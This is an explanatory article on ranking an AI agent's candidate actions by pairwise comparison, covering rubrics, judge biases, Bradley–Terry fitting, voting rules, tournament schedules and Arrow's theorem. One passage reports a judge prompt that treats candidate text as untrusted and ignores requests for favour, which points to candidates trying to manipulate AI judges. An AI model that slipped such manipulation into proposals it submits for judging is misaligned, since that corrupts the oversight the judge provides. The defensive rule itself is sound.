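# Comparing Proposed AI Actions in Pairs Against Fixed Criteria

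## What it means to compare two proposed actions against the same criteria

Pairwise comparison is a method of judging options two at a time by saying which is better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave it a scientific basis in 1927, and researchers have since applied it to attitudes, voting and chess ratings. It also helps with the newer problem of choosing an AI agent's next step. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as running commands, editing files or operating a web browser. At most points in a task, it can generate several possible next steps, and a person or another model has to pick one. This judge compares two of the proposed steps against a written list of criteria, says which does better, and repeats the process with other pairs until there are enough answers to rank the steps.

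### Actions, judges, criteria and rubrics

A *candidate action* is one of the things an AI system proposes to do, whether a single command, a plan, a reply to a user or a whole run. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, by Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), each candidate is a single step. At each turn of a task in a computer terminal, one model proposes four or eight next actions, another model picks one, and the system runs only that one. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), each candidate is a complete *trajectory*, meaning the full sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. The size of a candidate affects how it can be judged, because a finished trajectory contains evidence of what happened, while anyone choosing the next command has to predict what it will do.

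The *judge* is the person or model that compares or scores the proposed actions. Designers disagree about how much to show the judge. Bhandari and colleagues withhold the private reasoning behind each action, so that the judge considers only the actions themselves. The prompt in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes the reasoning for each action, with a warning to treat candidate text as untrusted data and ignore any request in it for special favour.

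A *criterion* is one stated respect in which the judge assesses actions, such as whether someone could undo them. A *rubric* is the written set of criteria that the judge receives, with any scale or weights. Rubrics come from educational measurement. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines a rubric for language models as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". According to the survey, a good rubric has criteria that are distinct from one another and that different judges can check and get the same answer. *Autorubric* (2026) adds descriptions of each level of performance. It also separates holistic rubrics, which yield a single overall score, from analytic rubrics, which yield a score for each criterion.

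### An example: the full disk

Suppose an agent looks after a server for an online shop. The disk is full, and the shop cannot record new orders until the agent frees space. Old logs, the files where programs record what they have done, take up most of the disk. The agent's standing instructions allow it to "trim log files". It proposes three actions, and the rubric has three criteria: speed, recoverability and permission.

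| Candidate action | Speed | Recoverability | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the old logs | A few seconds | No backup exists, so the logs are gone for good | Unclear: deleting a whole file may or may not count as trimming |
| B: move the logs to another team's disk | Ten minutes | Every line survives | The agent has access, but the other team has not agreed |
| C: strip out the debug lines | Forty minutes | The debug lines are gone; records of orders and errors survive | Plainly within the instructions |

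Debug lines are detailed notes that help programmers trace a fault. All the facts here are invented. A does best on speed, B on recoverability and C on permission, so the criteria conflict. The three words don't determine how to resolve that conflict.

### Three ways to ask for a judgement

In *pairwise comparison* the judge sees two candidates together and says which is better. A short prompt for the disk might read:

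> The server's disk is full. Action 1: delete the old logs. Action 2: move the old logs to another team's disk. Consider speed, recoverability and permission. Which action meets these criteria better? Answer 1 or 2.

In *pointwise scoring* the judge gives each candidate its own score without seeing the others:

> The server's disk is full. The agent proposes to delete the old logs. Consider speed, recoverability and permission. How well does this action meet these criteria, from 1 (very badly) to 9 (very well)?

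In *listwise choice* the judge sees every candidate at once and names the best, or ranks them all:

> The server's disk is full. Action 1: delete the old logs. Action 2: move them to another team's disk. Action 3: strip out the debug lines. Consider speed, recoverability and permission. Which action meets these criteria best? Answer 1, 2 or 3.

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantages and drawbacks of each format. Listwise choice presents all the alternatives in one call, but the judge has to sort out the whole set in a single response. Pointwise scoring splits the work into independent pieces that can run at the same time, but the scores are hard to keep on a common scale. A 6 for deleting logs should mean the same as a 6 for rewriting them, even though the judge never compares the two directly. Pairwise comparison directs attention to the difference between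 two options but takes more calls. Eight candidates need one listwise call, eight pointwise calls, or 28 pairwise calls if the judge compares every pair once. The three candidates in the disk case need one, three and three.

A system can use a pointwise score to decide whether a single proposed action is good enough to carry out. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a judge scores a coding agent's first proposal by itself. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead; otherwise, the system generates alternatives. A bare preference for A over B could not support this decision, because A might beat B and still be a bad idea. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) describes a simpler pointwise system in which a model gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each candidate action. The system averages each candidate's verdicts into a score, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score.

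Some methods combine these formats. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish pairwise ranking, where the judge only states a preference, from pairwise scoring, where it sees both candidates and gives each a number. One of their listwise prompts has the judge compare pairs of answers before ranking all seven. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, split a comparison by criterion. Several model judges each compare the same two candidates on one aspect, and the candidate with more votes advances to the next round. In the disk example, that would mean asking three separate questions about A and B, one each for speed, recoverability and permission.

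However the judge answers, someone still has to turn the pairwise verdicts into a ranking. The best-known method is the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each candidate's strength from its wins and losses.

### What people use the comparisons for

The first use is choosing an agent's next action. Kang and colleagues have a model propose several terminal commands, compare them in pairs, and pass on only the winner for execution. The second use is training. The same researchers collected about 117,000 pairwise responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and trained a smaller judge to reproduce them. The third use is evaluating agents. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs at points where the work could go in either of two directions, hid what came later, and tested whether models could pick the direction that had turned out better.

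The harm from a bad verdict depends on how the verdict is used. If the agent acts on it, the old logs may be gone within seconds. In training, the next model learns to copy the mistake. In an evaluation, the verdict doesn't affect any disk, but it may lead people to trust the wrong agent with one later.

### What "fixed" criteria fix

Fixing the criteria means fixing their wording, so that evaluators judge every pair of actions by the same rubric and don't rewrite "recoverability" halfway through because an action they favour is doing badly on it. This is useful, but it leaves a lot undecided.

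Weights are the clearest case. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the usual formula for a rubric score. The judge decides for each criterion k whether the action meets it, recording v = 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the score is the weighted sum

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The words of a criterion and its weight are separate inputs, and a designer can change either alone. *Rubricon* (2026) labels criteria Critical, Major or Minor and gives them relative weights of 5, 3 and 1.

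If "fast" means within fifteen minutes, and an action counts as recoverable when the records of orders and errors survive, then action B passes on speed and recoverability, and action C passes on recoverability and permission. If speed is Critical, recoverability Major and permission Minor, B scores 8/9 and C scores 4/9. If speed and permission swap labels, B scores 4/9 and C scores 8/9. The wording of the criteria and the judge's yes-or-no answers are the same in both calculations, so the change in weights alone reverses the ranking.

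The short pairwise prompt above gives no weights, so the judge has to supply its own and may use different ones for the next pair. Guan and Du make the weights explicit by letting users add an aspect and decide how much it counts. Giving every aspect one vote is also a choice of weights, because it counts them all equally.

Thresholds matter just as much. If "fast" means within an hour, C meets all three criteria and scores 1 whatever the weights. A designer might also make permission a requirement, which would exclude B before any scores are added, however fast it is.

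Judges can interpret the same criterion differently. One may read "recoverability" to mean that every line can be recovered, in which case C fails; another may care only about the records a person would need to investigate a fault. They may also disagree about whether deleting a file counts as "trimming" it. Longer wording can reduce these disagreements but not eliminate them. The wording of a rubric also doesn't determine its layout. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) vary and test the order of the criteria and the order of the options on a scoring scale.

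Finally, the designer has to decide whether the judge may answer "neither", which can mean either a tie or a rejection of both candidates. Guan and Du let a judge declare a tie, reasoning that two candidates may be equally right or equally wrong and that a forced choice would add noise. Bhandari and colleagues rule out rejection by telling the judge that exactly one candidate will proceed. Under the prompt in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), if no candidate advances the task, the judge should choose the least irreversible step that checks the situation or recovers from an error. In the disk example, the sensible answer may be to ask the other team first, but a judge that can only say A, B or C cannot give that answer unless somebody adds asking to the list of candidates.

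### Three ways a verdict can go wrong

A *framing effect* is a change of verdict caused by a change in wording that leaves the facts the same. Suppose the judge prefers C to B when it reads that C "keeps 70 per cent of the log lines", but prefers B when it reads that C "destroys 30 per cent of the log lines". Both phrases describe the same outcome. A test for framing effects must reword the description without adding facts. If the new description also said that the logs have no backup, the judge could reasonably change its verdict.

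The order of the candidates can also affect the verdict. A judge might pick A over C when A comes first, then pick C when the two are swapped. This is *position bias*, a tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears. A *swap test* asks the same comparison in both orders, and the *reversal rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers a different candidate after the swap. Interpreting that rate also requires the *repeat flip rate*, which is how often the verdict changes when the judge gets exactly the same question again. If the verdict changes on one repeat in ten, a reversal rate of one in ten is no evidence that order matters.

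A judge's scores can contradict its choices. For example, it might give A a 6 and C a 7 when scoring each action separately, but choose A when comparing the two. This is called *score–choice inconsistency*. A judge's choices can also contradict each other. *Transitivity* means that if a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a *cycle*, and no set of three scores could agree with all three choices.

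### What different kinds of evidence can show

Bhandari and colleagues prove that letting a judge select an agent's actions does not worsen the agent's expected overall result, provided the selected actions are on average at least as good as what the agent would otherwise have done. The average is taken over the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof covers every judge that meets this condition, but it cannot establish that a particular judge meets it.

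Experiments can test what causes verdicts to change. The researcher changes one thing, such as the order of the two actions, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the verdicts change. If they change by sufficiently more than they do under repetition alone, the order affected those judges' verdicts on those questions. This does not show which verdict was right, and an experiment with human volunteers is only indirect evidence about a language model.

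Measuring one judge repeatedly shows how stable its answers are and whether they are consistent with each other, but not whether they are correct. A judge that recommends deleting the logs every time has a repeat flip rate of zero and may still be wrong every time.

A direct test of usefulness requires a trial that measures outcomes. Kang and colleagues run an agent with and without a comparison step, keep the model that proposes the commands unchanged, and count how many tasks the agent completes. Pan and colleagues take their correct answers from what later happened in recorded runs. Such trials measure outcomes, which the other methods leave out, but they may not show why the agent did better or worse, and their results depend on what the researchers count as success. For example, a test that checks only for free disk space would pass action B even though the other team had not agreed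 to it.

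## How pairwise verdicts become a ranking

Reasonable rules for turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking can order the same candidates differently. The simplest rule counts wins. Much of the theory instead treats each verdict as noisy evidence about each candidate's hidden strength, an idea psychologists developed for judgements of things like weight and handwriting.

### Thurstone's noisy perceptions

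In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples several times will not always prefer the same one. He explained this by proposing that the perceived quality of each sample fluctuates around its own typical value S, with its own standard deviation σ. At each comparison, the observer perceives one value for each sample and prefers the sample with the higher value.

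For two samples with typical values S₁ and S₂, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

The number x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve where the area below it equals the share of comparisons that sample 1 wins. It is zero when the samples win equally often and grows as sample 1 wins more. The correlation r describes how the two perceived values fluctuate together. An observer in a generous mood may see both samples as better than usual, which makes r positive. An unusually good sample can also make its neighbour look worse, and this contrast makes r negative.

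Thurstone described five cases of the law, which differ in how much they assume. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the correlation is zero and all the spreads are equal, and uses that common spread as the unit of measurement. The law then becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂. If a judge prefers action C to action B in 76 per cent of comparisons, the two are one unit apart; at 92 per cent they are two units apart. The win rates therefore give distances as well as an order. Distances based on lopsided results are less reliable, so Thurstone gave those results less weight. One extra win in 100 moves the estimate by about 0.04 units when the share is 55 per cent, and by about 0.39 units when it is 98 per cent.

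### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to a 1928 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry did not know of when they arrived at the same formula. Each candidate i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

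pᵢⱼ = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Suppose the three actions for the full disk have different strengths. C (strip out the debug lines) has strength 4, B (move the logs to another team's disk) has strength 2, and A (delete the logs) has strength 1. Then C beats B with probability 4/(4+2), or 2/3. B beats A with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 4/5.

The same model has a logistic form. If λᵢ is the natural logarithm of πᵢ, then

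pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ)).

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Here the log strengths are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. C is as far above B as B is above A, so the probability that C beats B equals the probability that B beats A.

The odds are 2 to 1 that C beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats A, so they must be 4 to 1 that C beats A. This multiplication rule is the model's central assumption. It lets someone predict the result of a comparison the judge never made, but it also means the model cannot represent a judge that prefers C to B and B to A yet objects to C specifically when the alternative is A.

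Thurstone's model of fluctuating perceptions also leads to the Bradley–Terry formula if the fluctuations follow a different distribution. Thurstone used the bell curve, which arises when each perception is the average of many small impressions. If each perception is instead the largest of those impressions, the fluctuations typically follow a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry win probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them seldom matters for a ranking.

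The strengths also predict listwise choice. Under an axiom the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, a judge shown all three actions picks each with probability proportional to its strength: 4/7 for C, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for A. C is twice as likely to be picked as B whether or not A is on the list. Anyone with access to a judge can test this by asking for both pairwise and listwise choices.

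### Fitting the strengths

In practice the verdicts come first and the strengths are unknown. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the strengths under which the observed verdicts would have been most probable. If cᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the quantity to maximise is the product, over all pairs, of

pᵢⱼ^cᵢⱼ × pⱼᵢ^cⱼᵢ.

At the maximum, each candidate's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

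Suppose a judge makes 30 comparisons of each pair. C beats B 20 times, B beats A 20 times and C beats A 24 times, so C has 44 wins, B has 30 and A has 16. Zermelo's procedure starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each one by

πᵢ ← wᵢ / Σⱼ [mᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)],

where wᵢ is the number of wins for i and mᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. From a start of 1, 1 and 1, the first round gives 1.47, 1 and 0.53. Later rounds spread the values further until they settle in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. At that point another round changes nothing: for C, 44 / (30/6 + 30/5) = 44/11 = 4.

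Only the ratios between strengths matter. As *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) explains, multiplying every strength by the same constant doesn't change any prediction. For example, strengths of 40, 20 and 10 give the same predictions as strengths of 4, 2 and 1.

The fit can also fail, usually because the judge is very consistent. If C wins every comparison, raising its strength always makes the data more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. The mathematician L. R. Ford described the condition for finite estimates in 1957. However the candidates are divided into two groups, each group must contain a candidate that has beaten one from the other at least once. A judge whose answers always follow the same order breaks this condition. The order is then clear but the distances between candidates are not, so an analyst who wants finite numbers has to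 add a penalty or a prior assumption against extreme strengths.

Repeating a comparison doesn't necessarily add information. The ranking model assumes that verdicts are independent once the candidates' strengths are known, but if a language model answers the same prompt identically 30 times, the analyst has only one independent observation. The basic formula also has no term for which candidate the judge saw first, although the order can change how likely an AI judge is to pick each one.

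### What the fit does to a cycle

A Bradley–Terry fit always returns a ranking or a tie, even when the verdicts contain a cycle. The table compares the orderly verdicts above with a second set, which also has 30 comparisons per pair.

| Pair | Orderly verdicts | Verdicts with a cycle | Fitted prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | 20–10 | 30–0 | 20–10 |
| B against A | 20–10 | 30–0 | 20–10 |
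| C against A | 24–6 | 14–16 | 24–6 |

In the cyclic set, C beats B, B beats A, and A narrowly beats C. The win totals for C, B and A are again 44, 30 and 16, so the fitted strengths are again 4, 2 and 1. The model predicts that C will beat A in 80 per cent of comparisons, but C won 47 per cent.

Hamilton and colleagues give the general reason why the fit cannot distinguish the two columns of data. The fit depends only on each candidate's total wins and the number of comparisons for each pair. Reversing one win from each step of a cycle changes neither, because every candidate in the cycle loses one win and gains another.

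A perfectly balanced cycle does not show up in the fitted strengths at all. If C beats B, B beats A and A beats C by 20 to 10 each, all three have 30 wins and the fit gives them equal strengths. A judge that decided all 90 comparisons by coin toss could easily produce the same estimates. An analyst can catch both problems by comparing the predicted and observed win rates for each pair, but a system that keeps only the fitted strengths has discarded the observed rates.

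### Counting wins instead

A designer can skip the model and count. The *Borda score* of a candidate is its average chance of beating a rival:

b(i) = [1/(K − 1)] Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, summing over the K − 1 rivals.

A candidate's *Copeland score* is the number of rivals it beats more often than not. A candidate that beats every rival this way is a *Condorcet winner* and always has the highest Copeland score. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that some candidate always has the highest Borda score, but a Condorcet winner may not exist. MSLR-WEB10k, a well-known web-search dataset, has no Condorcet winner.

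In the cyclic verdicts above, each action beats one rival, so Copeland scoring produces a three-way tie. It gives A's 16–14 win over C the same credit as C's 30–0 win over B. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) treats ignoring the margin of victory as a key drawback and adds a threshold, β, to address it. A candidate earns a full point only if its win rate exceeds 0.5 + β, and if neither candidate's does, each gets half a point. With β at 0.05, A and C draw. C then has 1.5 points, B has 1 and A has 0.5, the same order as the win totals.

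Borda and Copeland can also disagree when there is no cycle. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) describes a candidate c that beats every rival with probability 0.51, and a candidate b that loses narrowly to c but always beats the others. With ten candidates, Borda chooses b, which scores about 0.94 to c's 0.51. Copeland chooses c because it beats nine rivals and b beats only eight.

A judge asked to choose between b and c would choose c slightly more often than not, so it seems odd to carry out b. But c wins all nine of its comparisons narrowly, and a small error in any of them could mean it is no longer the Condorcet winner. Borda avoids that fragility, but its result depends on which other actions are in the pool. If the agent had proposed only b and c, c would have won under either rule, but adding eight weak proposals is enough to put b first under Borda. This matters for AI agents because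 the same model usually generates the whole pool and may fill it with minor variations on one idea.

Such disagreements are not rare. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) found that the Copeland and Borda winners coincided in only 51.49 per cent of cases in sampled data on search-engine ranking methods. The rate may differ for comparisons of an agent's actions, but this result is a good reason to choose the rule deliberately.

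When the judge compares every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the candidates in the same order as their win totals, but also estimates how far apart they are. The fit is more useful when some candidates have been compared with stronger candidates than others have. Suppose C has been compared only with B, winning 12 of 20 comparisons, while B has also been compared with A, winning 18 of 20. B has won 26 of its 40 comparisons, or 65 per cent, and C has won 60 per cent, so ranking by win rate puts B first even though C beat it. The fit puts C first, with strengths of 13.5 for C, 9 for B and 1 for A, because it takes into account that C's only opponent was a strong one.

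Shah and Wainwright (2015) make the strongest case for counting in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. They rank candidates by the number of individual comparisons each one wins. They call this method Copeland, but it is closer to Borda as defined above. Their guarantee doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula or on any kind of transitivity. It does require every pair to have the same chance of being compared, which rules out the lopsided schedule in the last example.

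How hard it is to find the best k candidates depends on the gap between the k-th and the next, measured by how often each would beat a randomly chosen candidate. With n candidates and r comparisons of every pair, the critical gap is proportional to √(log n / (nr)). Counting wins is almost certain to succeed when the gap is at least 8 times that quantity. When the gap can be as small as 1/7 of it, every method fails at least one time in seven on some set of win probabilities. Another method could therefore improve on counting only by a constant factor. Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

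### How orderly the judge has to be

The rules agree when the judge's win probabilities are orderly enough, and mathematicians have defined several degrees of order. *Weak stochastic transitivity*, as *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) states it, requires that if i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* also constrains the size of the advantage. In the same case, i must beat k at least as often as i beats j, and at least as often as j beats k.

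Suppose C beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats A with probability 0.8. Weak transitivity requires C to beat A with probability at least 0.5, and strong transitivity requires at least 0.8. Bradley–Terry allows only one value, about 0.90, because the odds must multiply. One intermediate condition, the relaxed version in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), takes the advantage over one half that strong transitivity requires and divides it by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, C would need to beat A with probability at least 0.7.

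Shah and Wainwright point out that strong transitivity is enough to make the order by Borda score agree with the underlying order. Weak transitivity does not guarantee this agreement. The example of b and c is weakly transitive, because c beats b and both beat everything else, but it is not strongly transitive. Since b beats the weaker candidates with certainty, c would have to as well, but c beats them only 51 per cent of the time.

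Real comparisons often don't meet these conditions. Shah and Wainwright cite several studies, going back to 1959, in which formulas like Bradley–Terry's fit the data poorly. A designer can still use such a formula as a summary, but its predictions for pairs the judge never compared are less trustworthy than the observed win rates.

### Counting circular triads

A judge whose underlying preferences are perfectly transitive will still sometimes produce a cycle by chance. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and each pair is compared once, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 18 per cent of trials produce a cycle. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce one in 25 per cent of trials.

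The statisticians M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith devised a way to measure this in 1940. Beineke and Harary, in *The Maximum Number of Strongly Connected Subtournaments*, describe their measure as the relative number of consistent and cyclic triples. A cyclic triple, or *circular triad*, is a cycle of three candidates. Nobody has to inspect every triple to count them. In a consistent triple exactly one candidate beats the other two, and a candidate with a wins is that candidate in a(a − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total gives the number of circular triads:

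d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2.

Suppose five candidates have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They form ten triples, of which 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 are consistent, so two are circular. Five candidates can produce at most five circular triples. Kendall's coefficient of consistence is one minus the actual number divided by the maximum, here 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. It is 1 when no triples are circular and 0 when as many as possible are. Ten candidates form 120 triples, of which at most 40 can be circular. A judge who tossed a coin for each verdict would average 30, so an AI judge whose verdicts contain 30 circular triples is no more consistent than chance.

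The number of circular triads doesn't show whether the cycles affect the choice of the best action. In the example with five candidates, one action beats all the others, so both cycles involve only the other four and don't affect that choice. Counting triads is also somewhat arbitrary. *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* (1961) points out that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads instead of longer cycles. Another measure is the smallest number of verdicts that need to be reversed to remove every cycle. In this example, the two circular triads share a verdict, and reversing it removes both.

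### Which pairs to compare

A full round robin compares every pair of n candidates once, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A knockout eliminates one candidate per comparison and takes n − 1. A third schedule compares each new candidate with the current best and keeps the winner, which also takes n − 1. A swap test doubles each of these counts.

| Schedule for ten candidates | Comparisons | With swaps | Result |
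|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 45 | 90 | A full ranking, with any cycles visible |
| Knockout | 9 | 18 | A winner and a rough idea of the rest |
| Current best against each newcomer | 9 | 18 | A winner |

Schedules that use few comparisons are vulnerable to a single wrong verdict. Suppose a judge prefers the best of eight candidates to each of the others with probability 0.8. The best candidate must win three rounds to win a knockout, so its chance of winning is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

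When each new candidate challenges the current best, the result depends on the order of the queue. If the best candidate starts at the front, it must win seven comparisons in a row, with probability 0.21. If it comes last, it needs to win only one, with probability 0.8. A system that feeds candidates to the judge in the order the agent thought of them would favour late ideas just because they came late. Shuffling the queue removes this systematic advantage, but the best candidate's chance of winning still depends on where it happens to land.

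Repeating the matches helps if the judge's errors are independent. In a best-of-three match, the stronger candidate wins with probability 0.896, and its chance of winning three rounds in a row rises to 0.72. This takes at most 21 comparisons for eight candidates, compared with 28 for a round robin. But if the judge misunderstands one of the actions, it will probably repeat the mistake in all three comparisons of a match.

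A single round robin is not always much better than a knockout at finding the best candidate. Suppose there are four candidates, three of them equally good, and the best beats each of those three with probability 0.8. The best wins a knockout with probability 0.8², or 0.64. In a round robin, it wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.512. It wins exactly two with probability 0.384, and then finishes first a third of the time if ties are broken at random. Its total chance of finishing first is again 0.64, though the round robin takes six comparisons instead of three. The extra comparisons do, however, rank the losers and can reveal verdicts that contradict each other.

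A knockout hides such contradictions because it leaves out the comparisons that would complete a cycle. If C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, the candidate that sits out the first round always wins, so whoever draws up the bracket unknowingly chooses the winner. For example, if A sits out, C beats B and then loses to A.

Swapping also requires a rule for split verdicts. When the judge prefers C in one order and B in the other, a round robin can give each candidate half a win. A knockout must advance one of them, so it needs a tie-break, such as another comparison or a coin toss. A designer who can run more comparisons than a knockout but fewer than a round robin can compare a random sample of pairs, but some candidates may be left out if the sample is small. Shah and Wainwright show that below a certain sampling rate, at least √n of the n candidates, on average, will have no comparisons,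 and no method can rank a candidate that the judge has never seen.

### The missing zero point

None of these methods shows whether the top action is acceptable. Suppose the agent's only proposals for the full disk were to delete the order database, wipe the entire disk or close the shop for good. The judge's pairwise verdicts could still be consistent, and the fit could return the same strengths as before, 4, 2 and 1, even though all three actions are terrible.

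A comparison measures only the difference between two values, so adding the same amount to every value doesn't change any comparison. Thurstone wrote in 1927 that the origin of the scale was arbitrary, and he used one of the items as zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying every strength by a constant has the same effect, because it adds the same amount to every log strength.

Thurstone later tried to find a true zero. *The Measurement of Value* includes his 1952 talk on experiments then in progress, in which he described asking several hundred people to compare possible birthday presents, including whether they would rather have gifts A and B together or gift C alone. Suppose that on an arbitrary scale A scores 5, B scores 4 and the two together score 6. If the value of the pair is the sum of its parts, every score must be 3 too high, and the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 3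 for the pair. The method assumes that values add up, which Thurstone thought reasonable for a handful of presents. It suits an agent's actions badly because they are often alternatives that can't be combined, such as deleting the logs and moving them.

A simpler remedy is to add "do nothing" to the list of candidates. Suppose the fit gives it a strength of 3, alongside 4 for C, 2 for B and 1 for A. Setting the log strength of doing nothing to zero puts C at +0.29, B at −0.41 and A at −1.10. C is the only action that the judge tends to prefer to leaving the disk alone, and it would win only 57 per cent of those comparisons. Adding "do nothing" to a round robin of ten candidates raises the number of comparisons from 45 to 55. Comparing it only with the eventual winner adds one comparison, or two if the pair is judged in both orders.

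The zero point depends on how well doing nothing is described. Leaving the disk full for ten minutes while a person answers a question is very different from leaving it full all weekend. Doing nothing can also be a terrible option. The shop cannot record orders while the disk is full, so a judge might reasonably prefer every proposal to inaction, including moving the logs onto a disk whose owners have not agreed to it.

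A minimum standard deals with that problem. The designer writes down what any action must satisfy, such as destroying no order records and staying within the agent's permissions, and the judge checks each candidate against it separately. This is a pointwise judgement, like the score threshold in *SWE-VERIFIER*, so the judge may apply it unevenly. Checking every candidate before the comparisons takes one call each but reduces the number of comparisons. If four of ten candidates fail, a round robin of the rest takes 15 comparisons instead of 45. Checking first also stops unacceptable actions from affecting the Borda scores of the others. Checking only the winner takes fewer calls in total when most candidates are acceptable, but if the winner fails, the system has to move down the ranking, and a knockout produces only a partial one. If every candidate fails, the system needs another option,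 such as generating new proposals or asking a person.

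## Why several fixed criteria may still give no single order

Random error can cause a cycle in a judge's verdicts, but a cycle can also occur when the judge makes no errors. In the example of the full disk, the agent could delete the old logs (A), move them to another team's disk (B) or strip out the debug lines (C). The facts give these three options a clear order on each criterion.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
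|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Recoverability | B | C | A |
| Permission | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares actions A, B and C on speed, permission and recoverability, and always picks the action that is better on more criteria. A beats B on speed and permission, B beats C on speed and recoverability, and C beats A on recoverability and permission. These answers form a cycle, so they don't give a single order. Repeating the comparisons doesn't help, because the judge gives the same answers every time, whichever action is listed first, and there is no error to average out.

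May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that we should expect circular preferences from people who choose by several criteria. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes his informal test, in which he asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners. A was very intelligent, plain and well off; B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The orders on intelligence, looks and wealth match the three rows of the table above.

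Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If carelessness had caused the cycles and either direction had been equally likely, the chance of all 17 going the same way would have been about 1 in 65,000. The other 45 students gave a consistent order, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence alone. Counting criteria is therefore only one of the rules people use.

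Requiring a larger majority of criteria doesn't prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a rule that ranks one option above another only if it is better on at least eleven of twelve equally important criteria. Even under this rule, twelve options are enough to produce a cycle.

Incomplete descriptions can also cause cycles. In an experiment that Bar-Hillel and Margalit cite, people gave more weight to a criterion when they had scores on it for both options. Suppose a scholarship committee with this habit sees two grades for each student. X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. The committee prefers X to Y because of English, Y to Z because of history, and Z to X because of maths. An agent's proposals could easily have similar gaps, with one including how long the action will take and another including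 whether anyone can undo the action. The remedy is to describe every action on every criterion.

### Criteria as voters

The Marquis de Condorcet found the same cycle in elections in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with three voters whose rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, the three orders in the disk example. Each voter is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

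The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better voting rule could avoid this. He proved that no rule can meet five conditions at once when there are at least three options and two voters. With criteria in place of voters, the conditions are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of orders on the separate criteria.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
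- **Weak Pareto:** an action that is better than another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no criterion always decides the overall order of two actions whenever it separates them.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two actions depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.

Counting criteria pair by pair meets every condition except social ordering. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates the theorem to show that any rule that meets the other four conditions must also fail this one, by giving an intransitive result for some combination of orders.

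Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem applies to criteria. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Samir Okasha argued that it threatens the rationality of choosing between scientific theories by their simplicity, scope and fit to data. Susan Hurley had argued that it does not apply to moral criteria, because a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank the same options in only one way, so a rule for weighing moral reasons need not handle every conceivable combination of rankings.

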